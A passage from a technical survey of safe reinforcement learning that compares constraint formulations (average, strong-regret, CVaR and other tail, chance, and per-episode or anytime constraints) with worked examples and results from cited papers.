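For the alternating policies with ε = 5, the bound is 2,500/5 = 500, which is exactly right. Weak regret yields no such bound. With a rate of K^0.93, the share of unsafe rounds is at most K^(−0.07)/ε, which goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If we take ε = 1 and ignore the constants, the bound is still nearly 40% after a million rounds and takes on the order of 100 trillion rounds to reach 10%. A √K rate would give 0.1% after a million rounds. The 2024 theorem shows that efficient methods can avoid cancellation in principle, but it guarantees little for training runs of realistic length.

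The simulations in the same paper are more encouraging. Müller and colleagues compared their method with its unregularised counterpart in a small, randomly generated environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The unregularised method kept violating the constraint throughout training, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. But the unregularised method did better on weak regret, so anyone using only that measure would have picked the less safe algorithm. Changing the step size affected the frequency of the unregularised method's oscillations but not their size.

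The experiment by Müller and colleagues shows that cancellation happens in practice, but two of their choices keep it from showing how common it is. They made reward and safety conflict, since otherwise the constraint would have been easy to satisfy and no oscillation would have occurred. They also tuned the settings by hand, because the theorem's settings would have needed a great many rounds to show any benefit.

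Later work improved the rate. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, gradually reduce the regularisation during training and reach K^(6/7), or about K^0.86. With high probability, their latest policy converges to an optimal one, and only a finite number of rounds exceed any given tolerance, even if training never ends. Stradi and colleagues reach √K with an efficient method that sets the multiplier to zero if the estimated cost is within budget and to a large fixed penalty otherwise. Zuo and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not extend to the latest policy. Strong regret of √K still allows an occasional bad round at any time, including the last round.

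Zuo and colleagues use a safety margin: their algorithm aims for a budget slightly stricter than the real one and relaxes it as data accumulate. Earlier algorithms also used margins, but their proofs let the sum of all the margins offset the sum of all the errors, so they still relied on cancellation between rounds. Under the strong measure, the margin in each round has to cover the error in that round. Zuo and colleagues therefore let the margin shrink no faster than the errors do, in proportion to k^(−1/6) in round k. Strong regret for cost then stays nearly constant however long training lasts, but the reward loss grows to about K^(5/6) over K rounds. In their experiments, they multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious, so the good results do not test the guarantee as proved.

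| Method | Strong regret, cost | Strong regret, reward | Guarantee for the latest policy? | Needs a known safe policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √K | √K | No | No |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | √K | √K | No | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | Yes, within a chosen error | No |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | Yes | No |
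| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | No | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | Nearly constant | K^(5/6) | Yes | No |

### What it takes to have no unsafe round at all

None of these guarantees rules out unsafe rounds early in training. Müller and colleagues (2024) explain that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because a system that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. Suppose a robot has two untested routes, one with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100, and can't tell which is which. If it takes route A with probability p, its expected cost is 100p if A is the dangerous route and 100(1 − p) if B is. One of these expected costs is at least 50, so no first policy is guaranteed to meet a budget of 25.

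A known safe policy solves this problem. Suppose there is a third route that the designer knows costs 5, and that no route costs more than 100. The robot can now take the known route 80% of the time and an untested one 20%. Its expected cost is at most 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24, so it explores and still meets the constraint. The further the known route's cost is below the limit, the faster the robot can learn. If that route cost 20 instead of 5, the robot could take an untested route on only about 6% of its trips.

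*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm computes a pessimistic estimate of each policy's cost, which is high wherever data are scarce. At first it runs only the known safe policy. Once the pessimistic estimate for that policy has fallen below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within budget. With high probability, every round then meets the constraint, and the loss of reward grows roughly as √K.

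Liu and colleagues prove that the total violation stays bounded even when the designer knows only that a safe policy exists. But they sum the signed differences over all rounds before taking the positive part, so safe rounds still cancel unsafe ones. The total can therefore stay bounded even if every second round breaches the constraint.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues also solves a linear program in every round, which limits it to small environments. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends safety in every round to environments with a very large number of states. Its method describes each combination of state and action by a list of features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, instead of using a table of states. An earlier method for this setting allowed violations and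 needed computation on the order of K^H, where K is the number of rounds and H is the number of steps in each round. For 1,000 rounds of ten steps, that is about 10³⁰ operations.

In each round, the new algorithm searches for the smallest weight on safety at which the policy meets the constraint even under a pessimistic estimate. If the largest permitted weight is not enough, it runs the known safe policy instead. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the algorithm uses this fallback only a logarithmic number of times, so it doesn't get stuck being too cautious. The loss of reward again grows roughly as √K.

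The assumptions are demanding. The transition probabilities, reward and cost must all be linear in the features, and the designer must know the right features in advance and supply a strictly safe policy. The proof covers only a single constraint and a finite set of actions. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the policy's safety margin, so halving the margin at least doubles the bound. Kitamura and colleagues note that all existing algorithms with this kind of safety guarantee share that dependence, and that nobody knows whether it is necessary.

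More recent work still requires a known safe policy. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee safety in every round for systems that pursue several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use. They suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could serve as the known policy in autonomous driving. They also stress that the existence of a safe policy does not protect a system that hasn't found it. When their algorithm has to find one, it violates the safety constraints to some extent in an initial phase, although the total violation does not grow with the length of training.

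### If training happens in a simulator

Much of this effort is unnecessary if nobody gets hurt during training. A simulated car can crash a million times and use up only computing time, so the policy that matters is the one the developer releases. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, evaluate the final policy their algorithm returns. Under "relaxed feasibility" its expected cost may exceed the budget by a small ε, and under "strict feasibility" it may not exceed the budget at all. They also bound the violation during training, but they let rounds under the budget cancel out rounds over it.

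For systems trained entirely in simulation, this is a good reason to ignore strong regret but a weaker reason to ignore oscillation, since the final policy may come from the wrong part of the cycle. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that people deploy a single policy, not an average of everything the system tried in training. A mixture policy would solve the problem in theory, but the developer would have to store all the earlier policies, which is impractical for large models. Tran and colleagues instead prove that the latest policy converges in environments with many states, using the same kind of regularisation as the 2024 work.

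Simulation is also not always possible. Liu, Li and Yang themselves observe that in robotics and autonomous driving a system often has to collect its data by acting in the world. The earlier objection to cancellation applies in full to that part of the learning.

### Safe rounds can still contain unsafe episodes

Strong regret prevents cancellation between rounds but still allows it within a round, because Jₖ averages the cost over all the episodes a policy could produce, while the system runs only one. Under ordinary Lagrangian training, the delivery robot takes the fast route in every fourth round, and its strong regret over 1,000 rounds is 18,750. A policy that takes the fast route with probability 25% in every round has an expected cost of 25, exactly the budget, so its strong regret is zero. Yet in both cases about 250 of the 1,000 trips have a cost of 100, four times the budget.

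Guarantees of zero violation have the same limit. "Episode-wise safety" in the title of Kitamura and colleagues (2025) means that the policy for each episode meets the constraint in expectation. The robot that explores an unknown route on 20% of its trips satisfies this condition, although any of those trips may cost 100. Li and colleagues also offer a version with limits on single steps, but these too apply to expected cost. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also treats limits on single steps as a separate problem from limits on whole episodes. To rule out a trip with a cost of 100, a designer has to constrain the realised cost C, and even zero strong regret doesn't do that.

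## The case for limiting the worst share of episodes

A drone flying among moving obstacles will sometimes come too close to one, however good its policy. A gust can push it off course, or an obstacle can turn towards it and leave it no time to react. Supporters of tail constraints accept that some episodes will go badly and want to limit directly how often that happens or how bad those episodes are. A limit on the mean does this only through Markov's inequality, which gives a very loose bound.

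*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a two-step episode. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or do nothing. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, so it meets the average constraint, but it moves twice and exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes. If only 10% of episodes may exceed the budget, the agent does best by moving twice in 10% of episodes and once in the rest, which lowers its expected reward from 1.8 to 1.1. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether exceeding the budget by 0.05 does any harm.

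### Limiting how often or how badly

A chance constraint limits how often episodes are in breach, which is equivalent to limiting a percentile of cost. For example, at most 5% of episodes have a cost above 25 exactly when the 95th percentile of cost is 25 or less. In finance, this percentile is called the value at risk, or VaR. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Yinlam Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as one that leads a robot to hit an obstacle. If all collisions are equally unacceptable, the designer only needs to know how likely one is.

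For other harms the size matters, and VaR doesn't reflect it. Policy C from the earlier comparison has a cost of 20 in 99% of episodes and 400 in the remaining 1%. Its 95th-percentile cost is 20, and it would still be 20 if the cost in the bad episodes were four million.

VaR can also mislead when risks are combined. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise cost nothing. The 95th percentile is zero for each robot. But the chance that at least one has a bad episode is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of their combined cost is 100. CVaR, the average cost of the worst share of episodes, doesn't have this defect. Over the worst 5%, it is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the two robots' sum of 160.

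### Estimating CVaR from a test

To estimate CVaR at the 10% level, Tetteh and Fleming run a finished policy for 100 episodes, sort the costs from lowest to highest and average the last ten:

CVaR(0.1) ≈ (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10.

In a test of 100 episodes, the estimate for the worst 10% averages only the ten highest costs, so one of them can dominate it. For Policy C, the true value is 58. About 37% of such tests contain no bad episode and give an estimate of 20, so an evaluator with a budget of 25 would approve the policy. Another 37% contain one bad episode and give 58, and 18% contain two and give 96. At the 1% level, the estimate would be the cost of a single episode, and at the 0.1% level, a test needs 1,000 episodes for the tail to include even one.

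There is a second way to compute CVaR, which needs no sorting:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α.

Here ν is a threshold, and only the part of a cost above it counts. For Policy C with α = 0.1, a threshold of 20 gives 20 + (0.01 × 380)/0.1 = 58. A threshold of 25 gives 62.5 and a threshold of 10 gives 148. The threshold that gives the lowest result is the VaR, which is 20 here. The formula turns CVaR into an expected value with one extra number to adjust, which Lagrangian training can handle.

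### Training against the worst episodes

Chow and colleagues use the formula in an algorithm that learns the threshold ν alongside the policy and the multiplier λ. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm raises ν if more than a share α of them exceeded it and lowers ν if fewer did. It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is over budget. The policy incurs a penalty of λ/α for each unit of cost above ν and none for cost below it. With ν = 20 and α = 0.1, an episode with a cost of 400 incurs a penalty of 3,800λ, and one with a cost of 20 incurs none. Under an average constraint, the penalties would be 400λ and 20λ. For a chance constraint, they use a similar method in which every episode over budget incurs the same penalty.

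Since the penalty depends on the total cost of the episode, the best action depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. Chow and colleagues therefore add the running total to the state. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, though a very different policy may be better. In a test on online advertising, their CVaR constraint kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

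In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) use sampled episodes to estimate how changing the policy would move the percentile itself. They report that their method met its percentile limits and achieved higher reward than competing methods.

A weakness of learning from sampled tails is that most episodes aren't in the tail. With α = 0.01, 99 of 100 episodes provide no information about how to reduce the cost of the worst ones. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, note that the noise in the policy updates can grow in proportion to 1/α, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% may make it ten times greater. They avoid the problem by training five networks to predict cost and penalising actions on which the predictions disagree. This makes the policy cautious where data are scarce, but they stress that disagreement is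 not a probability of harm and that the method does not guarantee safety.

### Predicting the distribution of cost

Another remedy is to learn the whole distribution of future cost. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given state. An ordinary cost critic predicts only the expected cost. The critic in WCSAC (short for worst-case soft actor critic) also predicts the variance. If costs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

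CVaR(α) = μ + k(α) × σ,

where k is about 0.80 for the worst half of episodes, 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. The algorithm is otherwise ordinary Lagrangian training with CVaR in place of the mean. It can learn from every step, since the critic predicts a tail cost for each action, including those in episodes that end well.

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing a hazard. The budget was 15. They trained each version three times and ran the resulting policies for 300 episodes in all.

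| Constraint in training | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The policies that Yang and colleagues trained with a limit on mean cost met that limit, but the worst tenth of their episodes accounted for 99% of the total cost. Their tail was far worse than that of the unconstrained policies. With only three training runs, one bad run could explain that difference, but an evaluator who looked only at the mean would have missed it. Constraining the worst 10% brought the tail within budget, although some episodes still exceeded it. It also gave the lowest reward of the five.

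Limiting the worst share of episodes can be expected to reduce reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a stricter focus on the worst episodes leaves fewer policies that satisfy the constraint, and that how many remain also depends on how random the environment is.

Assuming a bell curve is risky because it represents rare disasters badly. Policy B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives an average of about 63 for its worst 10% of episodes, but the true average is 100. For the worst 1% of Policy C's episodes, the formula gives an average of about 125 instead of 400.

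The same group addressed this in a follow-up, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022). They invented a game in which an agency sends spies on missions. Each mission leaves traces, which count as the cost, and the agency retires spies early if they gather too little information. Spies who retire early have low total costs and the others have high ones, so the distribution of costs has two peaks. When they constrained the worst 10% of episodes, the bell-curve version of WCSAC exceeded the limit. It was reliably safe only when the constraint covered 70% of episodes or more. A second version, which predicts the percentiles of cost directly without assuming a shape, met the limit at every level they tried but became overcautious at the strict ones.

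Yang and colleagues also constrained the worst half of episodes in three navigation tasks, with a budget of 8 in the simplest and 25 in the other two. The percentile version was the only method to meet the limit in all three. In the task where a simulated car had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the method's reward was 0.64, compared with 21.36 with no constraint. "Worst case" in *WCSAC* can therefore mean the worse half of all episodes, which is far from its usual meaning.

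A policy that meets its CVaR limit in training may still exceed it in a test. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a critic predicts discounted cost from a given state onwards, while an evaluator measures the undiscounted cost of complete episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains with a CVaR constraint but, as they also observe, reports mean cost in its benchmark tables, so those tables can't show whether the constraint worked.

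### Keeping a robot safe for a whole run

In robotics, researchers often define a safe set, such as all positions at least 10 cm from any obstacle, and require the robot to stay inside it for the whole run with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) proves that such a constraint allows a better trade-off between reward and safety than a limit on cumulative cost. A limit on unsafe steps, as in the earlier example, can reject a policy that only rarely leaves the safe set.

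The difficulty is that breach probabilities, unlike expected costs, don't add up step by step. Lu and Yi restore a step-by-step calculation by keeping track of the remaining budget. Suppose a robot is about to take an action that costs 3 out of a remaining 5. With probability 0.9 it will reach open floor, where a robot with 2 left has a 1% chance of exceeding its budget. With probability 0.1 it will reach a crowded aisle, where the chance is 40%. The action's breach probability is then

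0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.9%.

Applied backwards from the end of the episode, this calculation gives the breach probability of any policy. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them from samples and use the most pessimistic values that fit the data. They also round the budget down and every cost up, so that all errors are on the side of caution. One set of samples can then certify any number of policies without separate tests of each one.

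Certification takes many more samples close to the limit. If ρ is the gap between the tolerated breach probability and that of the policies the algorithm competes with, the number of samples needed for safety grows as 1/ρ². Narrowing the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.1 multiplies that number by 100, and Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Their own algorithm also relies on a planner to find the best certified policy, which may take impractically long, and its use of tables limits it to small environments.

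Mestres and colleagues apply constraints of this type to real robots. One is a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk, squat and crawl, and the other is the small drone mentioned earlier. For squatting, the safe set required the humanoid's base to stay at least 40 cm above the ground. The constraints allowed up to 10% of the humanoid's runs and 5% of the drone's to be unsafe. Their algorithm first computes the update that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, would make to the policy. It makes that update if the estimated effect on safety is acceptable, and otherwise makes the closest update whose estimated effect is acceptable.

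In simulation, Mestres and colleagues measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. On the walking task, their method had far fewer such episodes than ordinary PPO, for a similar reward. On squatting, it was safer than CPO with a higher reward, and safer than Lagrangian training with about the same reward. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did as well as the new method when the penalty was well chosen, but the best penalty varied greatly between tasks and nobody knew how to choose it in advance. The policies worked on the real robots without further training, and the drone dodged obstacles flying towards it.

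These demonstrations are impressive, but they do not establish the stated probabilities. Training directly on whether an episode stayed safe tended to stall, possibly because one yes or no per episode is too little to learn from. Mestres and colleagues therefore trained on a cumulative cost instead. An unsafe step adds almost 1 to this cost, and a safe step subtracts up to δ divided by the number of steps. Without discounting, a policy whose expected total is zero or less must be safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. But they did discount, because it worked better in practice. For the humanoid's 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula for the resulting loss of safety gives an upper bound of about 300% on the probability of an unsafe run, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with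 the safety they achieved, and that the experiments don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

### Averaging inside the tail

CVaR reduces the problem of cancellation but does not remove it. A Policy D with a cost of 250 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the other 99 would still meet a budget of 25 on its ten worst episodes. Those ten episodes average 25 because nine of them are 25 under budget, which offsets the one that is 225 over.

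CVaR is still much stricter than the mean. If a share p of episodes cost at least t, and p is no larger than α, the CVaR is at least p × t/α. A policy that meets the limit must therefore satisfy

p ≤ α × d/t,

which is Markov's inequality made tighter by a factor of α. With a budget of 25, the average constraint lets 2.5% of episodes cost 1,000, and the constraint on the worst 10% lets 0.25% do so. If that cost represents a death, one episode in 400 is a high rate.

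Defenders of tail constraints can reply that a designer who worries about Policy D should put more weight on the very worst episodes. Spectral risk measures make this possible. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, define them as weighted averages of the percentiles of cost:

ρ(C) = the integral of q(u) × w(u) from u = 0 to u = 1,

where q(u) is again the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The weights w(u) must not be negative, must never fall as cost rises, and must integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of zero on the cheapest 90% of episodes and of 10 on the rest gives CVaR at the 10% level. VaR is not a spectral risk measure, because it puts all the weight on one percentile and none on the higher costs beyond it.

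The weights can also rise within the tail. A simple way to arrange this is to average the CVaR of the worst 10% and the CVaR of the worst 1%:

| Policy | Mean | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Average of the two CVaRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 24 every time | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| B: 0 in 90 episodes, 100 in ten | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C: 20 in 99 episodes, 400 in one | 23.8 | 58 | 400 | 229 |
| D: 0 in 99 episodes, 250 in one | 2.5 | 25 | 250 | 137.5 |

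With a budget of 25, Policy D now fails by a wide margin, but low-cost episodes can still offset a high-cost one within the worst share. A policy with a cost of 400 in one episode out of 1,000 and 0 in the others scores 22 on the combined measure and passes. This cancellation disappears entirely only if all the weight is on the maximum, which makes the constraint a limit on every episode rather than on the worst share.

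### Who chooses the share

The mathematics does not determine whether the share should be 10%, 1% or 0.1%. For a service that makes a million trips a year, a chance constraint at these levels allows 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 breaches. The tolerable number depends on what a breach does, who suffers it and what they would lose without the service. Chittepu and colleagues, who apply spectral measures to language models, suggest that a medical system may need almost no tolerance for harmful answers, while a general assistant can accept more. They leave the choice of spectral weights to whoever deploys the system.

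The share of unsafe episodes also means little without the length of an episode. The drone's episodes last ten seconds, so ten minutes of flight contains 60 of them. If each had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the drone would get through all 60 safely less than 5% of the time. A designer could make the same policy look much safer by shortening the episodes.

Defenders reply that every alternative involves the same judgement. The average constraint is a CVaR constraint with a share of 100%, and few people who use it have argued for that number. A designer who uses a tail constraint must at least state the share, and others can then dispute it. This is a good reply in principle, but in practice the share may reflect what an algorithm can learn and a test can measure, because smaller shares mean noisier training and longer tests. The worst half of episodes was workable in Yang and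 colleagues' navigation experiments, but that share would be hard to defend to someone the robot might injure.

They also reply that some tolerance for risk is unavoidable. If a sudden gust has a one-in-a-million chance of blowing the drone into a wall whatever the drone does, then no policy is safe with probability one. A requirement of perfect safety would reject every policy, but a tail constraint can still distinguish careful policies from reckless ones.

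## The case for requiring every episode to comply

Some budgets apply to each episode separately. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car that must drive from one city to another without running out of fuel. If the tank runs dry halfway, it doesn't help that the same policy usually arrives with fuel to spare. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues that a policy that lands a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. A tail constraint that allows 1% of landings to be bad would accept that policy. Supporters of strict constraints want a specification that doesn't allow any fraction of episodes to fail.

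### Three kinds of strict limit

The almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of every episode. If costs are never negative, an episode that ends within budget was within budget throughout. If some costs are negative, an episode can exceed the budget partway through and still end within it. For example, a trip that needs 60 litres of fuel before a 30-litre refill has a net use of only 30 litres, but a car with a 50-litre tank would run out before the refill. McMahan and Zhu therefore require the running total to stay within budget at every moment, which they call an anytime constraint.

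A strict constraint can also forbid certain states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t, where xₜ is the state and h is positive only in the unsafe region. For a drone, h could be 10 cm minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. This is equivalent to assigning a cost of 1 to every step in an unsafe state and setting the total budget to zero. The survey by Wachi and colleagues uses "state constraint" for a weaker requirement, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

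Finally, the step-by-step constraint sets a limit for each step, and this limit may vary from step to step. In the general formulation by Wachi and colleagues, the system may not have access to a step's limit until it reaches that step.

### Adding the unspent budget to the state

Sauté RL (from "safety augmented") enforces a limit on the total cost of every episode. It leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the environment in three ways:

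1. The state gains an extra number z, the unspent share of the budget, which starts at 1.
2. After each step, z falls by the cost of that step divided by the budget: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d.
3. Whenever z is below zero, a fixed penalty of −n replaces the reward.

The general formula also divides z by a discount factor, but Sootla and colleagues set that factor to 1 in their experiments.

Suppose a robot has a budget of 25, an episode of six steps and a penalty of 200. At each step it can hurry, for a reward of 1 and a cost that depends on how crowded the floor is, or go slowly, for a reward of 0.5 and no cost. Here it hurries for the first four steps:

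| Step | z before | Cost | Reward | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 0 | −200 | −0.08 |
| 6 | −0.08 | 0 | −200 | −0.08 |

The total reward is −396. If the robot had gone slowly from step 4 on, z would have stayed at 0.08 and the total would have been 4.5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn to be careful when z is low. Every episode starts with z = 1, so a surplus in one episode can't offset a breach in another.

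Sootla and colleagues combined this method with PPO and two other standard algorithms on a task where a pendulum must swing up while avoiding a range of angles. They trained each version five times and ran each policy for 100 episodes. No episode exceeded the budget of 30, whereas some did under CPO and Lagrangian training. They describe their policies as safe with probability one, although 500 episodes can't prove that.

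A second task, balancing a double pendulum, showed that averages can hide breaches even in a deterministic environment. CPO and Lagrangian training produced policies that prioritized reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so the safer episodes offset the breaches in the average.

On a robot-arm task with a budget of 10, Sootla and colleagues measured costs during training:

| Constraint | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task score |
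|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 | −60.85 |
| Mean cost (CPO) | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 | −60.88 |
| Mean cost (Lagrangian) | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 | −61.15 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 | −60.91 |
| Every episode (Sauté) | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 | −61.35 |

CPO, Lagrangian training and the CVaR method all kept mean cost below the budget of 10, but at least a tenth of their episodes exceeded it. Sauté RL kept at least 99% of episodes within budget and gave up less than 1% of the task score, though the comparison somewhat favors it because the Lagrangian methods had not converged. In a navigation task with a budget of 20, some of Sauté RL's training episodes also exceeded the budget. Its mean cost during training was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was 0, so the few episodes with any cost must have averaged about 22 or more.

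### Why the policy needs a memory

In the six-step example, hurrying is fine at step 1 and a mistake at step 4, even if the robot's surroundings look the same. A policy that ignores past cost can't distinguish the two situations. McMahan and Zhu prove that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

In a two-step example, the budget is 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent can wait, for no reward and no cost, or act, for a reward of 1,000 and a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost acts whenever that cost was 0, and earns 500 on average. An agent without memory must always wait, because acting would risk a total cost of 2. Increasing the reward widens the gap between the two agents without limit.

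The agent only needs to remember the running total. Castellano and colleagues prove, for costs of 0 or 1 per step, that a policy based on the current state and the remaining budget can do as well as one that uses the entire history. McMahan and Zhu prove a similar result for more general costs and add that the best policy needs no randomness. Random policies are often optimal under an average constraint, but under a strict one every action they might take has to comply, so always taking the best of those actions does at least as well.

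Castellano and colleagues plotted histograms of damage per episode for their example, in which each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage. Under a strict limit of five, every episode incurs five units of damage, whereas under average limits the damage varies between episodes. Tightening the average limit from five to one reduces the share of episodes above five units from a third to 1.6%, but it also lowers the expected reward from five to one.

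In a second version of the example, a move left causes damage only 60% of the time. The policy with the strict limit goes left until it has suffered five units of damage, so it earns a reward of at least 5 in every episode and about 8.3 on average. The policy with an average limit of five has the same average reward, but it earns no reward in 11% of its episodes.

Sootla and colleagues tested the value of memory by removing z from the state while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy left part of its budget unused and scored much worse. On the single pendulum, the change did little harm because all episodes started near the same position and had used similar amounts of the budget by any given step.

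### From a limit on the total to limits on single steps

The formulation by Wachi and colleagues also covers a limit on an episode's total cost if each step's limit is set to the remaining budget. In the six-step example, the limits for the first four steps are 25, 15, 10 and 2. Hurrying at step 4 costs 4, which is over the limit of 2, so this rule forbids it in advance, whereas Sauté RL punishes it afterwards. Step limits are also easier to check, because the cost of the next action depends only on the present situation, while the total cost of an episode depends on everything the policy does later.

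Their algorithm, MASE, works as follows:

1. Predict the cost of each available action, with an error margin.
2. Permit only actions whose predicted cost plus error margin is within the current limit.
3. If the next state offers no such action, make an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the system to its starting point.
4. Penalise the action that led there, more heavily when the error margin is small.

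If 0.5 is left in the budget and an action's predicted cost is 0.3, MASE permits the action when the margin is 0.1 but not when it is 0.3. MASE penalizes a stop less when margins are wide, because the stop may have been unnecessary.

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two Safety Gym navigation tasks with a budget of 20. MASE stayed within budget in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL exceeded the budget in some episodes, and CPO and Lagrangian training did so repeatedly, even after they had converged. MASE ended up earning less reward than the other methods. It also relied heavily on emergency stops, which ended 154 of 500 episodes in one task and 397 of 500 in the other, including 24 and 46 of the last 100.

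Each step in these tasks has a safety cost of at most 1, so MASE permits every action until less than one unit of budget remains. Until then, only the penalty for emergency stops discourages the agent from using up the budget. Predicting costs still matters, because a method that ended episodes only after they exceeded the budget earned similar rewards but went over budget in most episodes.

Wachi and colleagues also compared MASE with SNO-MDP, an earlier method for fixed step limits, on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Neither method violated a fixed limit. When the limit changed over time, SNO-MDP violated the limit in 87 episodes and MASE in none, and MASE earned 2.4 times the reward.

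### When no policy complies

A strict constraint can be impossible to meet. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a system with a current limit of 0.1 in which every available action has a safety cost of 0.5. The usual version of Safety Gym may create such situations because it places obstacles at random. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazards in place to avoid "unsolvable problems", and Wachi and colleagues did the same. Both methods' good results on these tasks therefore come from environments where compliance was known to be possible.

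Proponents reply that a designer can work out whether a budget is large enough. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget k(s,a) as the smallest number of units of damage that the system must be able to afford if it takes action a in state s:

k(s,a) = the maximum over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + the minimum over a′ of k(s′,a′)],

where the damage is 1 if the step to s′ can cause any and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst luck, and the minimum assumes the best choice afterwards. If every action at the start needs a budget of 3 and the designer has allowed 2, no policy complies, and the designer knows how much more to allow. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a related idea, a set of states from which the remaining budget still leaves a safe action.

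Wachi and colleagues instead assume that some policy meets every limit with a margin and that an emergency stop is always available. The emergency stop is realistic for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight. They acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive in hazardous or remote places.

Even if a compliant policy exists, it may be hard to find. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under one anytime constraint is NP-hard, and that with two constraints it is NP-hard to find any compliant policy. The first proof uses the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each step offers an item, with the reward as its value and the cost as its weight.

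Their remedy is to round the costs. If the policy may exceed the budget by 10%, their algorithm solves test problems with 100 steps in about two seconds, while the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A designer who can't accept any overrun can plan with a budget of 22.7, so that exceeding it by 10% still stays within 25. This may sacrifice a lot of reward. For example, if the only worthwhile job costs exactly 25, the robot can no longer do it. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random problems, though, the loss was small.

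### When disturbances have no upper limit

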